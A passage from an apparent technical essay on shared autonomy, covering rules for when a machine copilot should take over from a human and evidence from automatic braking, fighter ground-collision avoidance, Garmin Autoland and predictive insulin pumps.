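The first part is sound and fairly simple. If no available action is better for the pilot's actual goal, the copilot's action can't be better for every goal, so the copilot never takes over. For other pilots, the proof gives the bound

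result with assistance ≥ pilot's result − βR[γ/(1 − γ)]²D

Here β is roughly the share of actions that the copilot replaces, R is the range of the reward on a single step, γ is the discount factor, and D measures how much the pilot's and copilot's policies differ, on a scale from 0 to 2. With γ at 0.99, the squared term is 9,801. If R and D are both 1 and the copilot replaces half the actions, the bound allows a loss of about 4,900 points, even though the best and worst possible results in such a task are only 100 points apart. The bound rules out any possible loss only when the copilot replaces about 1% of actions or fewer, so it provides no guarantee for a middling pilot.

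Another problem with the second part is that its proof wrongly assumes that whenever the copilot doesn't intervene, the pilot's action is at least as good as the copilot's for every goal. The copilot also doesn't intervene when its own action is better for all goals except one. A pilot who means to land at one site but mistakenly flies toward another would therefore get no help, because the action is ideal for the wrong site.

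A change to the three-state example shows that assistance can even make a moderately skilled user worse off. The user can still go left at the start, which earns a reward of 0.5, or go right to reach a second choice. Now there are two possible goals. Under one, going right at the second choice gives +1 and going left gives −1. Under the other, these rewards are swapped. The user knows which goal applies but gets confused at the second choice and picks at random.

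At the start, an expert would score 1 by going right whichever goal applies, so the copilot replaces the user's left turn. At the second choice, each direction is correct for one of the goals, so the copilot never steps in. The user scores 0 on average, compared with 0.5 without help. McMahan and colleagues write that interventional assistance "does not degrade human performance", but their theorem covers only the two extremes.

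### Results with simulated and human pilots

The method still did well in their experiments. One task was to move a simulated robot arm to targets that could appear anywhere within reach. A noisy simulated pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with assistance. A pilot who tended to repeat earlier actions went from 8.5 to 8.7, and an expert stayed at 18.8. When the copilot had to use guesses instead of being given the possible goals, the noisy pilot still reached 2.9, but the expert fell slightly to 18.0. When the same copilot was active at every step, none of these pilots hit any targets, perhaps because the copilot couldn't determine exactly where they were aiming.

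Eight people with no experience of Lunar Lander then made 90 flights each under each arrangement.

| | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No copilot | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Copilot active at every step | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Interventional assistance | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Takeovers clustered at the start of a flight, when the game gives the craft a random push, and just before touchdown. The copilot needed no adjustment for individual pilots.

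The always-active copilot had fewer crashes, though, so the better arrangement depends on how bad a crash is. If a landing on target earns 1 point and a harmless failure earns 0, interventional assistance scores higher until the penalty for a crash reaches about 5 points. If the penalty is larger, the always-active copilot scores higher, assuming these rates hold. With eight pilots, the difference of 4.6 percentage points in crashes could easily be chance.

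### Narrowing down the goal

McMahan and colleagues suggested removing unlikely goals from the comparison. A machine could go further and weight each goal by its probability, then take over when the expected gain across all goals exceeds c. Interventional assistance would then follow the break-even rule.

*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) describes BRACE, a system that uses such probabilities to decide how much to help. BRACE starts with all goals equally likely and raises the probability of those that fit the person's movements. It mixes the person's input with an expert program's, as in shared control. Halfway along a path, it identified the right target 91% of the time. In tests, the program's input had an average weight of 0.28 early in a movement, when the target was unclear, and 0.74 later. The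 weight was also high near obstacles.

Twelve people moving a cursor past obstacles to a target succeeded 72.1% of the time without help, 92.5% with interventional assistance and 98.3% with BRACE. They took an average of 5.07 seconds with interventional assistance and 3.30 with BRACE. In a simulation where a robot arm had to put a cube in one of three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time and interventional assistance 68%. This gap makes sense because, with three plausible bins, the copilot rarely has an action that is better for all of them.

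BRACE also outperformed interventional assistance in a robot arm task with a noisy simulated pilot, reaching 4.8 goals a minute compared with 3.7. Farhadi and colleagues added a tuned threshold to interventional assistance, which originally had none, so they did not test the exact rule of McMahan and colleagues. In the cursor study, people could see which target BRACE had inferred, which may also have helped.

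These results favour assigning probabilities to possible goals, but they don't settle whether switching or mixing is better, because BRACE changed both the use of probabilities and the way control is shared. Mixing can be dangerous when a driver steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, because the average of the two may go straight into it. Switching control completely from one to the other avoids this.

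Other recent work improves the copilot's actions more than the decision about when to use them. *FlashBack* (2025) speeds up copilots by removing noise in one step instead of many small ones. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) trains a copilot in simulation with a model of the pilot that stays close to recorded human behaviour, then uses the copilot for delicate work on a real robot. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out that copilots that correct single actions don't work out what task the person is attempting or plan a series of steps, and may struggle with tasks unlike those they were trained on.

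### Who acts after the takeover

Interventional assistance values each action by assuming that an expert will act afterwards, while the value-aware rule of Narayanan and colleagues assumes that the person will. The right assumption for a given takeover depends on what the machine will be able to do next.

The driver is at Far again. Each takeover subtracts half a point, and the machine must decide before it sees the driver's action. If the machine takes over and brakes, that gives −1.5. Leaving the driver in control gives −0.9 from the nine times in ten that they brake, plus a tenth of the value of Near, which depends on who would be in control there.

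| Who handles Near | Value of Near | Leave the driver alone at Far | Take over at Far | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The driver | −24 | −3.3 | −1.5 | take over |
| A flawless driver | −5 | −1.4 | −1.5 | wait |
| The machine, at a further cost of 0.5 | −5.5 | −1.45 | −1.5 | wait |
| The machine, but one time in ten it fails and leaves it to the driver | −7.35 | −1.64 | −1.5 | take over |

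If the machine can reliably take over at Near, the expert values are almost exactly right, even though no expert is driving. If this is its only takeover, the human values are right. A one-in-ten chance that the machine fails to take over at Near is enough to shift the decision back toward acting early.

In Lunar Lander, the expert assumption works because the copilot checks every frame and has no limit on takeovers, so it can usually repair whatever the pilot does next. In a chess game with two takeovers, the player makes nearly all the later moves, so human values did better in the chess simulations when the copilot took over only a small share of moves. Interventional assistance fails in the changed three-state example because the copilot initially relies on expert play that it can't later supply without knowing the goal. Before using expert values, a designer should therefore check that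 the machine can step in again in the states its takeovers lead to.

### Planning for later switches

The table works backward, from what happens at Near to the decision at Far. This removes the circularity that Narayanan and colleagues had to handle with an approximation. Banik and Hovakimyan's Flip-Team model does the same for longer tasks. Starting at the last step, it calculates the expected future cost with the person in control and with the machine in control, and the calculation at each earlier step takes every later switch into account.

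Let D be the future cost under the machine minus the future cost under the person. D is positive when the person would do better. A change of control costs h for the person's part in it and a for the machine's. If the person is in control,

- the person keeps control when D + h + a > 0
- both agree to hand control to the machine otherwise.

So the machine must be better by at least h + a before the person hands over. In the paper's version, costs grow with the square of the distance from the target, and the first condition becomes P̃ + H + A ≻ 0. P̃, H and A are matrices that stand for D, h and a, and the symbol ≻ means that the total is positive in every state except the target itself. (This H is a switching cost, not the harm of a needless takeover.)

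In the model, when the machine is in control and hasn't offered to give it back, a person who tries to take it back succeeds with probability p. An attempt costs h and saves D with probability p, so it is worth making when D exceeds h/p. An agreed return costs h + a and always works, so it is better than an attempt when D exceeds a/(1 − p).

Relying on overrides alone makes sense only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.6 with the paper's values of h = 0.3 and a = 0.2. Banik and Hovakimyan advise alerting people whose p falls below this threshold. The rule, as they describe it, keeps the machine in control until D reaches h/p. For a person with p = 0.3, that means D = 1, although by the model's costs an agreed return is already worthwhile at D = 0.5. If the person is inattentive, the machine should offer control back rather than wait for them to take it.

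In the test, a simulated drone had to descend to a set height in 30 steps of a tenth of a second each. The simulated human got there quickly but used a lot of control effort, while the machine was slower and used less. The researchers set p to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 near the end.

| Strategy | Average total cost | Switches | Time under human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
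| Machine only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human takes over when the drone is far from its target | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's total cost was 6% lower than the human's alone and 11% lower than the machine's alone. The paper's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which don't match these totals. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the distance rule's poor result to unnecessary switches, but that rule switched only half as often as Flip-Team, so bad timing seems a more likely cause.

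Flip-Team would need changes to serve as a takeover rule, because the machine can't gain control without the person's agreement. Its simulated human also follows a fixed formula and never makes mistakes. The computer works out the switching conditions in advance from average costs, so they don't respond to a mistake the person is making now. A designer could keep the backward calculation, drop the need for agreement, and add a model of human errors, but the simulation doesn't show how well that would work.

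### Acting early or at the last safe moment

Waiting usually makes a prediction more certain but leaves less to gain from acting on it. The best time to take over is often the last moment when acting would still fully work, because many people will have corrected themselves by then. In the example of the stopped car, the system needs 12.5 metres to brake on a dry road, so it can wait almost 1.2 seconds before it has to brake.

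That moment is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the system waited until the dry-road limit, the car would hit the stopped one at 10 metres per second. The designer needs a safety margin, but each extra metre makes the system take over from more drivers who were about to brake.

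A warning makes the wait more useful, because the person's response to it is also evidence. Suppose the alarm that is right 15% of the time leads to a warning for 100 people. Within a second, 90% of those who would have coped anyway react, as do 60% of those who were about to err. That leaves 8.5 people from the first group and 6 from the second who haven't reacted. The chance of an error among them is 6/14.5, or 41%, which is well above the 25% threshold. A takeover is now justified for them, though the alarm alone was too weak to justify one, and the more than 85 people who reacted keep control throughout.

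The delay must not reduce the gain too much. At 41%, a takeover is still worthwhile if G has dropped from 10 to 6 during that second, but not if it has dropped to 5. Inagaki and Sheridan point out the opposite risk for warnings, that waiting for certainty leaves the driver less time to respond. An early warning followed by a late takeover reduces both problems, if early warnings aren't so frequent that people start ignoring them.

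When nothing is urgent, the machine can wait for a convenient moment. Horvitz measured how long people looked at an email before they opened the calendar themselves. They took longer over longer messages, so he made LookOut wait longer before offering help with those. LookOut also did less when its confidence was lower. For example, it showed the whole week if it couldn't identify the day of a meeting. A car can similarly brake gently before it brakes fully.

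### Handing control back

Suppose the machine takes over whenever its estimate of p rises above 25% and hands control back whenever the estimate drops below 25%. If the estimate wavers between 24% and 26%, control will pass back and forth at every check. Engineers prevent this with two thresholds, as in a thermostat. The machine might take over above 25% and hand control back only below 10%.

In Flip-Team, with h + a = 0.5, an agreed change of control is worthwhile only when the other side is better by more than half a point, in either direction. Between those two thresholds, whoever has control keeps it. This band results from the cost of a change. Its width is twice that cost, and it disappears if changes cost nothing. Within the band, a machine keeps control for a while even when the person would do slightly better. Adding a charge for each step of machine control shortens that period.

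Interventional assistance has no such band, so control can change 50 times a second. That may be tolerable in Lunar Lander, where the pilot keeps working the joysticks during a takeover. The copilot receives the pilot's action on every frame and returns control as soon as that action is acceptable for at least one goal. A driver whose car has just braked by itself may have both feet on the floor. In that case, the absence of a bad action doesn't show that the driver is ready, and the car has to check for other signs, such as eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

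The moment the danger ends isn't always a good time to hand back control either. With the crash risks used earlier for a bend and a straight road, handing back control in the bend loses 10 points on average, and doing so on the straight loses 0.1. If the road straightens in eight seconds and each second of machine control loses 0.4 points, waiting for the straight loses 3.3 points in total instead of 10. The single takeover in the three-state example similarly did harm because the user got control back at a choice they couldn't handle.

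The person's input at the moment control returns also matters. If a driver has been turning the wheel while the machine blocks steering, the wheel may be well to one side when the block ends, and the car would swerve. The machine can avoid this by waiting until the person's input nearly matches its own, or by returning control gradually over a second or two, so that the two briefly share control. If the driver shows no sign of being able to resume driving, the machine can stop the car at the roadside.

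## False and missed takeovers in cars, aircraft and insulin pumps

A machine that takes over from people can fail by replacing the action of someone who would have done well enough (a false takeover) or by leaving a harmful mistake alone (a missed error). A takeover that comes too late to prevent all the harm falls between the two. Designers can often reduce one kind of failure only by accepting more of the other.

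Suppose 1,000 drivers approach a stopped car at 15 metres per second, and one of them will never brake. The system can act when the collision is three seconds, two seconds or one second away. The numbers of drivers who haven't yet braked are invented.

| System acts at | Drivers not yet braking | False takeovers | Crash on a dry road | Crash on a wet road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 seconds | 100 | 99 | prevented | prevented |
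| 2 seconds | 10 | 9 | prevented | prevented |
| 1 second | 2 | 1 | prevented | only softened |

Waiting until two seconds before impact to take over spares 90 drivers a false takeover and has no drawback. Waiting one more second spares another eight drivers, but on a wet road the car then hits the stopped car at about 9 metres per second.

Some false takeovers happen when the system detects a danger that isn't there, as when a car brakes for a steel plate in the road. Others happen when the danger is real but the system wrongly predicts that the driver won't brake in time. Drivers notice and complain when the car brakes for nothing, but if it brakes half a second before they would have, they may well think it rescued them.

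Many cars use trained neural networks to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, but they brake automatically according to a fixed rule. The aircraft and pump systems extrapolate a flight path or a blood sugar reading. Unlike the chess models, none of these systems learns to predict what its user will do next.

### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

The largest body of evidence on automatic emergency braking comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 US states, and estimated that the system reduces crashes into the back of another vehicle by 49%. The estimate was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023.

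Police reports cover only cars that crashed, so the researchers had to account for how much each group of cars was driven. They did this by counting the cars in each group that another vehicle had struck from behind, assuming that a car's own automatic brakes don't affect how often this happens.

| | Ran into another vehicle | Struck from behind | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.32 |
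| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.76 |

The ratio is 58% lower for the equipped cars. The published estimate is smaller because the researchers adjusted for driver age, weather, model year and other differences between the groups. Newer cars tend to crash less anyway and are more likely to have automatic braking.

The assumption about struck cars would fail if needless braking caused other drivers to hit equipped cars from behind. The comparison group would then be too large, and the system would look better than it is. With 10% more such crashes, a true reduction of 44% would appear as 49%. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested this with mileage records for small SUVs and pickup trucks. Per mile driven, equipped vehicles were struck no more often than unequipped ones, and possibly less often. The mileage method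 gave a 50% reduction in front-to-rear crashes and the older method 48%, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. False braking therefore probably doesn't cause many rear-end crashes, but it could still be common, since most needless braking presumably ends without a collision.

Some of the 49% benefit must also come from drivers who heard a warning and braked themselves, because every car with automatic braking in the study also had a collision warning. The researchers didn't know whether automatic braking was on when a car crashed, so cars whose drivers had switched it off still counted as equipped. This would make the estimate too low for a system in use.

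The benefit is somewhat larger for serious crashes. NHTSA reports 55% fewer front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse injuries. MITRE, the non-profit that runs PARTS, reports up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes, with the best results in the newest cars. Late braking would have this effect if it often turns a bad crash into a mild one.

Protection for people outside cars is much weaker. Pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9% (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%). The estimate was 26% before the researchers adjusted for other differences. Systems that steer a drifting car back into its lane reduced crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road by only about 5%. PARTS suggests that some drivers may have switched these systems off.

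### Where cars miss errors and where they brake for nothing

The 2025 study found that automatic braking prevented a smaller share of crashes for older drivers, in the dark, in bad weather, on curves, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) also found that equipped cars make up an unusually large share of crashes among older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. Curves and ice plausibly cause missed errors, because a curve can take the car ahead out of a sensor's view and ice lengthens the braking distance. The pattern for older drivers is harder to explain. These are associations, and they could also reflect who buys which cars and where they drive them.

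High speed makes both failures harder to avoid. For a stationary obstacle, the latest moment at which full braking still prevents the crash is

time to collision = speed / (2 × deceleration)

To stop before an obstacle on a dry road, a car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared must start braking 0.8 seconds before it would hit the obstacle if it is travelling at 15 metres per second. At 40 metres per second (90 mph), it must start 2.2 seconds before, when the obstacle is still about 90 metres away. A driver can also steer around the obstacle, and moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 15 metres per second, the last chances to brake and to steer therefore come almost together. At 90 mph, the car must start braking more than a second before an alert driver would have to steer, so a system that brakes in time to stop will sometimes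 do so when the driver was about to change lanes.

False braking has led to recalls and investigations. Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in 2021 because a software error could cause false collision warnings and sudden braking. In February 2022 US regulators opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead, and in 2024 they widened it to about 3 million cars. Honda suggested that some owners had misunderstood the system's limits. The original complaints came to about one for every 6,000 cars, but this is a poor guide to how often false braking happens, because few drivers will report a needless jolt to a regulator.

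In the United States, the dispute is now about how well automatic braking must work. The rule NHTSA issued in 2024 includes tests for false braking, in which a car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. It also requires systems to activate for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 90 mph. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that by April 2026, litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration had left carmakers unsure when or whether the rule would take effect.

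On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that it doesn't yet have good figures. The group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and a further danger to road users, in a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

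The European Union's legal deadlines came earlier. All new cars there have had to brake automatically for vehicles in front since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

### Pulling a fighter aircraft out of a dive

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. The US Air Force lost 34 F-16s and 24 lives this way between 1992 and 2004, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012). Earlier warning systems depended on the pilot to respond. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) argued that reducing these crashes much further would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

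The resulting system, Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the pilot doesn't respond to its warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright and starts a 5 g climb, according to Air Combat Command. The climb presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight.

A simplified calculation shows how long the system can wait. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 141 metres of height every second. If rolling upright takes one second, that uses the first 141 metres. The aircraft then follows a curve. Gravity cancels roughly one of the 5 g, leaving about 4 g (39 metres per second squared) to bend the path upward, so

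radius of the curve = speed² / acceleration = 200² / 39 ≈ 1,020 metres

height lost in the curve = 1,020 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 300 metres

The takeover must therefore start about 440 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. A pilot who starts the same recovery at 600 metres, little more than a second earlier, wouldn't need the takeover.

The system waits this long because of its design priorities. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* ranks preventing collisions, the system's purpose, third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Doing no harm means the system must never put the aircraft or pilot in danger. Not interfering means it must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.

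If this order were a strict ranking, it would favour a system that never acted, since that system would neither harm nor interfere. The first two priorities make more sense as limits, with the third as the aim within them. Pilots dive toward the ground on purpose, so a system that acted several seconds earlier would keep interrupting good attacks. A sudden 5 g climb in close formation could itself cause a crash.

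Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a student pilot in Arizona who passed out during a training manoeuvre of up to 8.4 g. The system recovered the aircraft from a steep descent. An unconscious pilot can't pull up, so this was very unlikely to be a false takeover.

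The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying into terrain and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those deaths. The saves recorded so far can't confirm that estimate. The system has made twelve saves since it entered service in 2014, about one a year, compared with 2.6 terrain crashes a year in the earlier period. These rates aren't directly comparable because the number of aircraft, the hours flown and the training have changed, and crashes avoided by a pilot pulling up after the warning presumably don't count as saves.

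The calculation can also fail. If the GPS position is wrong, the system compares the aircraft's path with the wrong part of the map. The stored terrain map doesn't show other aircraft, and researchers have developed a separate system for avoiding midair collisions. If a dive begins too low for a 5 g recovery, even an immediate takeover is too late. Bad data can also make a system act when it shouldn't. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a faulty sensor led the software to push the nose down repeatedly as the pilots tried to raise it.

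### Landing for a pilot who may be incapacitated

Garmin's Autoland takes over for much longer. It chooses an airport, flies there and lands. *Emergency Autoland Overview*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists three ways it can start. A pilot or passenger can start it by hand, which isn't a takeover. It can also start after the system detects erratic flying and steadies the aircraft, or after an automatic emergency descent, which begins when cabin pressure is abnormally low. In both automatic cases, it takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond.

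More than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland by October 2026, but only one real-world activation had been recorded (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The Air Current reports that Autoland apparently activated by itself after a sustained emergency descent. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

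The system declared over the radio that the pilots were incapacitated, according to AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado*, but they were not. In the recording quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025), the system announces "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes. The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio and changed another pilot's landing instructions to make room for it.

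Two conscious pilots with oxygen could probably have landed the aircraft themselves, so the only recorded activation may have been a false takeover in the strict sense. It was still reasonable, because lack of oxygen can impair people before they notice it, and a pilot who feels fine may be minutes from passing out. The pilots also chose to let the system continue, so the takeover became a task they had delegated. One event is too few to estimate how often Autoland would fail to act when a pilot needed it.

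### Insulin pumps that stop before blood sugar falls too low

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood sugar down, but too much can cause confusion, seizures or death. Many wear a pump that delivers a steady background dose and a sensor that measures their blood sugar every five minutes. Some pumps stop the background dose when they predict that blood sugar will fall too low. This is a takeover because the pump overrides the dose the user programmed.

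Basal-IQ, a system made by Tandem, fits a straight line to the last four blood sugar readings and extends it by 30 minutes. It stops the insulin if the projected value is below 80 milligrams per decilitre, or if the current reading is below 70, the usual limit for low blood sugar. If the last four readings are 130, 124, 118 and 112, blood sugar is falling by 6 every five minutes, so the projection is 112 − 36 = 76 and the pump stops the insulin. The pump restarts the insulin when the readings begin to rise, and it can't stop it for more than two hours in any two and a half.

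The pump has to predict low blood sugar because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. If the pump waited for a reading of 70 before stopping, blood sugar would often keep falling for some time. Many early stops will turn out to be unnecessary, since the user might have eaten something or the fall might have levelled off. But a needless stop does little harm. Someone who receives one unit an hour misses a third of a unit during a 20-minute stop. If a whole unit lowers their blood sugar by 50, it ends up about 17 higher than it would have been.

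In a home trial that David Maahs and colleagues published in 2014, 45 people aged 15 to 45 used an earlier system of this type at night. On randomly chosen nights, the system could stop the pump. Blood sugar fell to 60 or below on 21% of those nights and 33% of the others. But morning readings were above 180 after 27% of the nights with the system and 21% of the others.

Gregory Forlenza and colleagues tested Basal-IQ in 2018 with 103 people aged 6 to 72. Each used the pump for three weeks with the automatic stop and three weeks without it, in random order. The median share of time with blood sugar below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with the stop and 3.2% without it, or about 37 minutes a day compared with 46. The pump stopped insulin for an average of 104 minutes a day to achieve that 9-minute reduction, so most of the stopped time was probably unnecessary. Even so, average blood sugar was 159 mg/dL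 in both periods, and time above 180 didn't increase.

The trial participants already had fairly well-controlled diabetes, so the automatic stop had little time with blood sugar below 70 mg/dL to reduce. There was one severe episode of low blood sugar without the automatic stop and none with it, which is too few to show whether it prevents such episodes.

### Time, harm and the off switch

| System | Time from prediction to harm | Harm of a false takeover | Main protection against one |
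| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic braking | one or two seconds | startled driver, possible crash from behind | warns first and waits |
| Auto GCAS | a few seconds | spoiled mission, danger in formation | waits until almost the last moment |
| Autoland | minutes | disrupted air traffic, unwanted landing | checks whether the pilot responds |
| Predictive insulin stop | about half an hour | slightly higher blood sugar | resumes when readings rise |

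The pump has by far the most time, and its false takeovers do the least harm, so its break-even threshold is low and it can act on a rough forecast. The fighter system has very little time but still waits, because acting early does a lot of harm and the aircraft's path is much easier to predict than the pilot's intentions. More time doesn't always mean a machine should act sooner. Autoland can use some of its time to check on the pilot, but a pump that waits for its sleeping user to respond loses the benefit of predicting early.

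How often people switch a system off gives some idea of how they weigh its failures. IIHS researchers checked cars that owners had brought to dealers for service and reported in 2018 that front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but systems that warn about or correct lane drift were on in only 51%. This fits the finding of Inagaki and colleagues that drivers accept automatic braking more readily than interference with their steering. A simpler possible explanation is that drivers drift over lane markings much more often than they nearly crash into the car ahead, so lane systems have many more chances to annoy them. European law requires automatic braking to come back on each time the car starts, even if the driver had switched it off.

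In interviews that Nhut Ho and colleagues reported in 2017, F-16 pilots generally trusted Auto GCAS, largely because it had saved lives, but kept a healthy scepticism about it. They also said that an activation did not damage their reputation, which matters because needing rescue could embarrass a pilot. In the Basal-IQ insulin pump trial, 99% of participants completed both periods, and the typical participant wore the sensor more than 90% of the time. The participants were volunteers studied over three weeks, so these figures probably overstate how consistently people use such pumps in ordinary life.

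### Why field data seldom reveal a false takeover

Once a car has braked by itself, nobody can observe what the driver would have done, and asking drivers doesn't solve this. In a 2019 Consumer Reports survey, 57% of owners said at least one driver-assistance feature had kept them out of a crash. That seems too high given how rarely drivers crash, and it suggests that people often credit the car with preventing crashes they would have avoided themselves.

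An unconscious F-16 pilot could not have recovered the aircraft himself, so the takeover was necessary, but such clear cases are rare. With insulin pumps, researchers can randomly choose the nights on which the system is active and compare many nights to find how many episodes of low blood sugar it prevents. They still can't tell on which particular nights stopping the pump was necessary. Switching off ground collision avoidance at random would put pilots' lives at risk.

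Comparing equipped and unequipped cars also gives a total. If researchers knew how often the brakes activated, they could also put an upper limit on the share of takeovers that prevented a reported crash. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 automatic brakings and 51 rear-end crashes in a year, when similar cars without the system would have had 100. The system prevented 49 crashes, so at most 49 of the 1,000 brakings prevented a reported crash, and fewer if some drivers avoided a crash by responding to the warning. The other 951 or more would include false takeovers, brakings that made a crash milder and brakings that prevented small bumps nobody would have reported. PARTS recommends adding data transmitted by the cars on whether a system was on and whether it activated, which would give researchers the number of activations.

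## How people change when a machine may step in

A driver whose car can brake by itself may start to brake differently. This is adaptation, a change in the person's policy because a machine may take over. It can make the machine's predictions less reliable and distort estimates of how much takeovers help.

In the braking example, the driver at Near brakes unaided 80% of the time, and Near has a value of −24. If the driver comes to rely on the car and brakes only 60% of the time, the value of Near without a takeover falls to 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−100) = −43. A takeover now appears to gain 38 points instead of 19, but half of that gain only repairs harm the system caused, since Near would still have a value of −24 for the same driver in an ordinary car. Records of successful takeovers can therefore make a system look more useful as its users get worse at the task.

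People may adapt within a fraction of a second, over the few actions after a takeover, or over months of use, though there is least evidence about adaptation over months.

### Slower stopping when a machine usually stops for you

Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how quickly people can cancel an action. In the usual version, participants press a key as soon as a signal appears, but on a minority of trials a second signal means they should not press it. Science of Behavior Change (2017) describes the standard model, which Logan and Cowan presented in 1984, as a race between a process that produces the response and a process that stops it. Whichever finishes first determines what the person does.

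When a participant stops successfully, there is no key press to time, so researchers infer the stop-signal reaction time, which is how long the stopping process takes. Suppose the stop signal comes 200 milliseconds after the first signal and the participant fails to stop half the time. The stopping process must finish at about the same moment as the participant's median key press. If the median key press comes 450 milliseconds after the first signal, the stop-signal reaction time is about 250 milliseconds.

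Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition*, changed the task to resemble driving a partly automated car. Their 40 participants pressed a force-sensitive space bar to track something on a screen, much as a driver presses a pedal to hold a speed. When the screen turned red, they had to stop. In some conditions an automated system usually stopped for them. Patrick Bissett told the podcast Remaining Human that the researchers had warned participants the system would work only "most of the time".

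When the system didn't step in, participants stopped significantly more slowly than when stopping was entirely up to them. Bissett called the slowing profound and said nearly every participant showed it. Ordinary distraction doesn't explain the slowing, because participants had no phone to look at, were watching the screen and still pressing the key when it turned red.

Participants may have slowed because they were waiting to see whether the machine would act, which is reasonable if it usually does, or because they felt less responsible for stopping. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes an experiment in which people had to stop a shape from expanding, either alone or with a virtual partner that stepped in only if the shape grew dangerously large. According to the article, the bystander effect, in which people do less when someone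 else could act, extends to such partners.

Even a small delay in a driver's reaction can cause a crash. At 15 metres per second, a driver who reacts 0.2 seconds later (an invented figure) travels another 3 metres before braking. If they would otherwise have stopped 2 metres short of the car ahead, they now hit it at about 4 metres per second.

Real drivers may slow down less than these participants did. The machine in the experiment stepped in on most stop signals, while drivers can go years without the car braking for them, so they have much less chance to get used to it. A red screen is also less frightening than a crash. Bissett doesn't think the result is a reason to remove the automation from cars, because when a machine does step in, it often stops much faster than a person would.

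The result weakens one argument for late takeovers, that most people correct themselves if the machine gives them time. If drivers start waiting to see whether the car will brake, fewer will correct themselves. A lack of response also becomes harder to interpret, since the driver could be looking at a phone or paying attention and waiting for the car to act.

### Worse moves after the best move

The effect just after a takeover is easier to study in chess, though the best experiment used advice rather than takeovers. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, describes a study of about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI tool showed players the best move at certain critical moments (an action signal). In others, it flagged the moment as critical but didn't suggest a move (an attention signal). They played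 the remaining games without help.

Players who were shown the best move (the action signal) did better on that move but made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. The attention signal improved the critical move less, but it also improved the moves that followed. Players did better with either signal than with no help. For expert players, the attention signal provided more than 70% of the benefit of the action signal, while weaker players benefited less from it.

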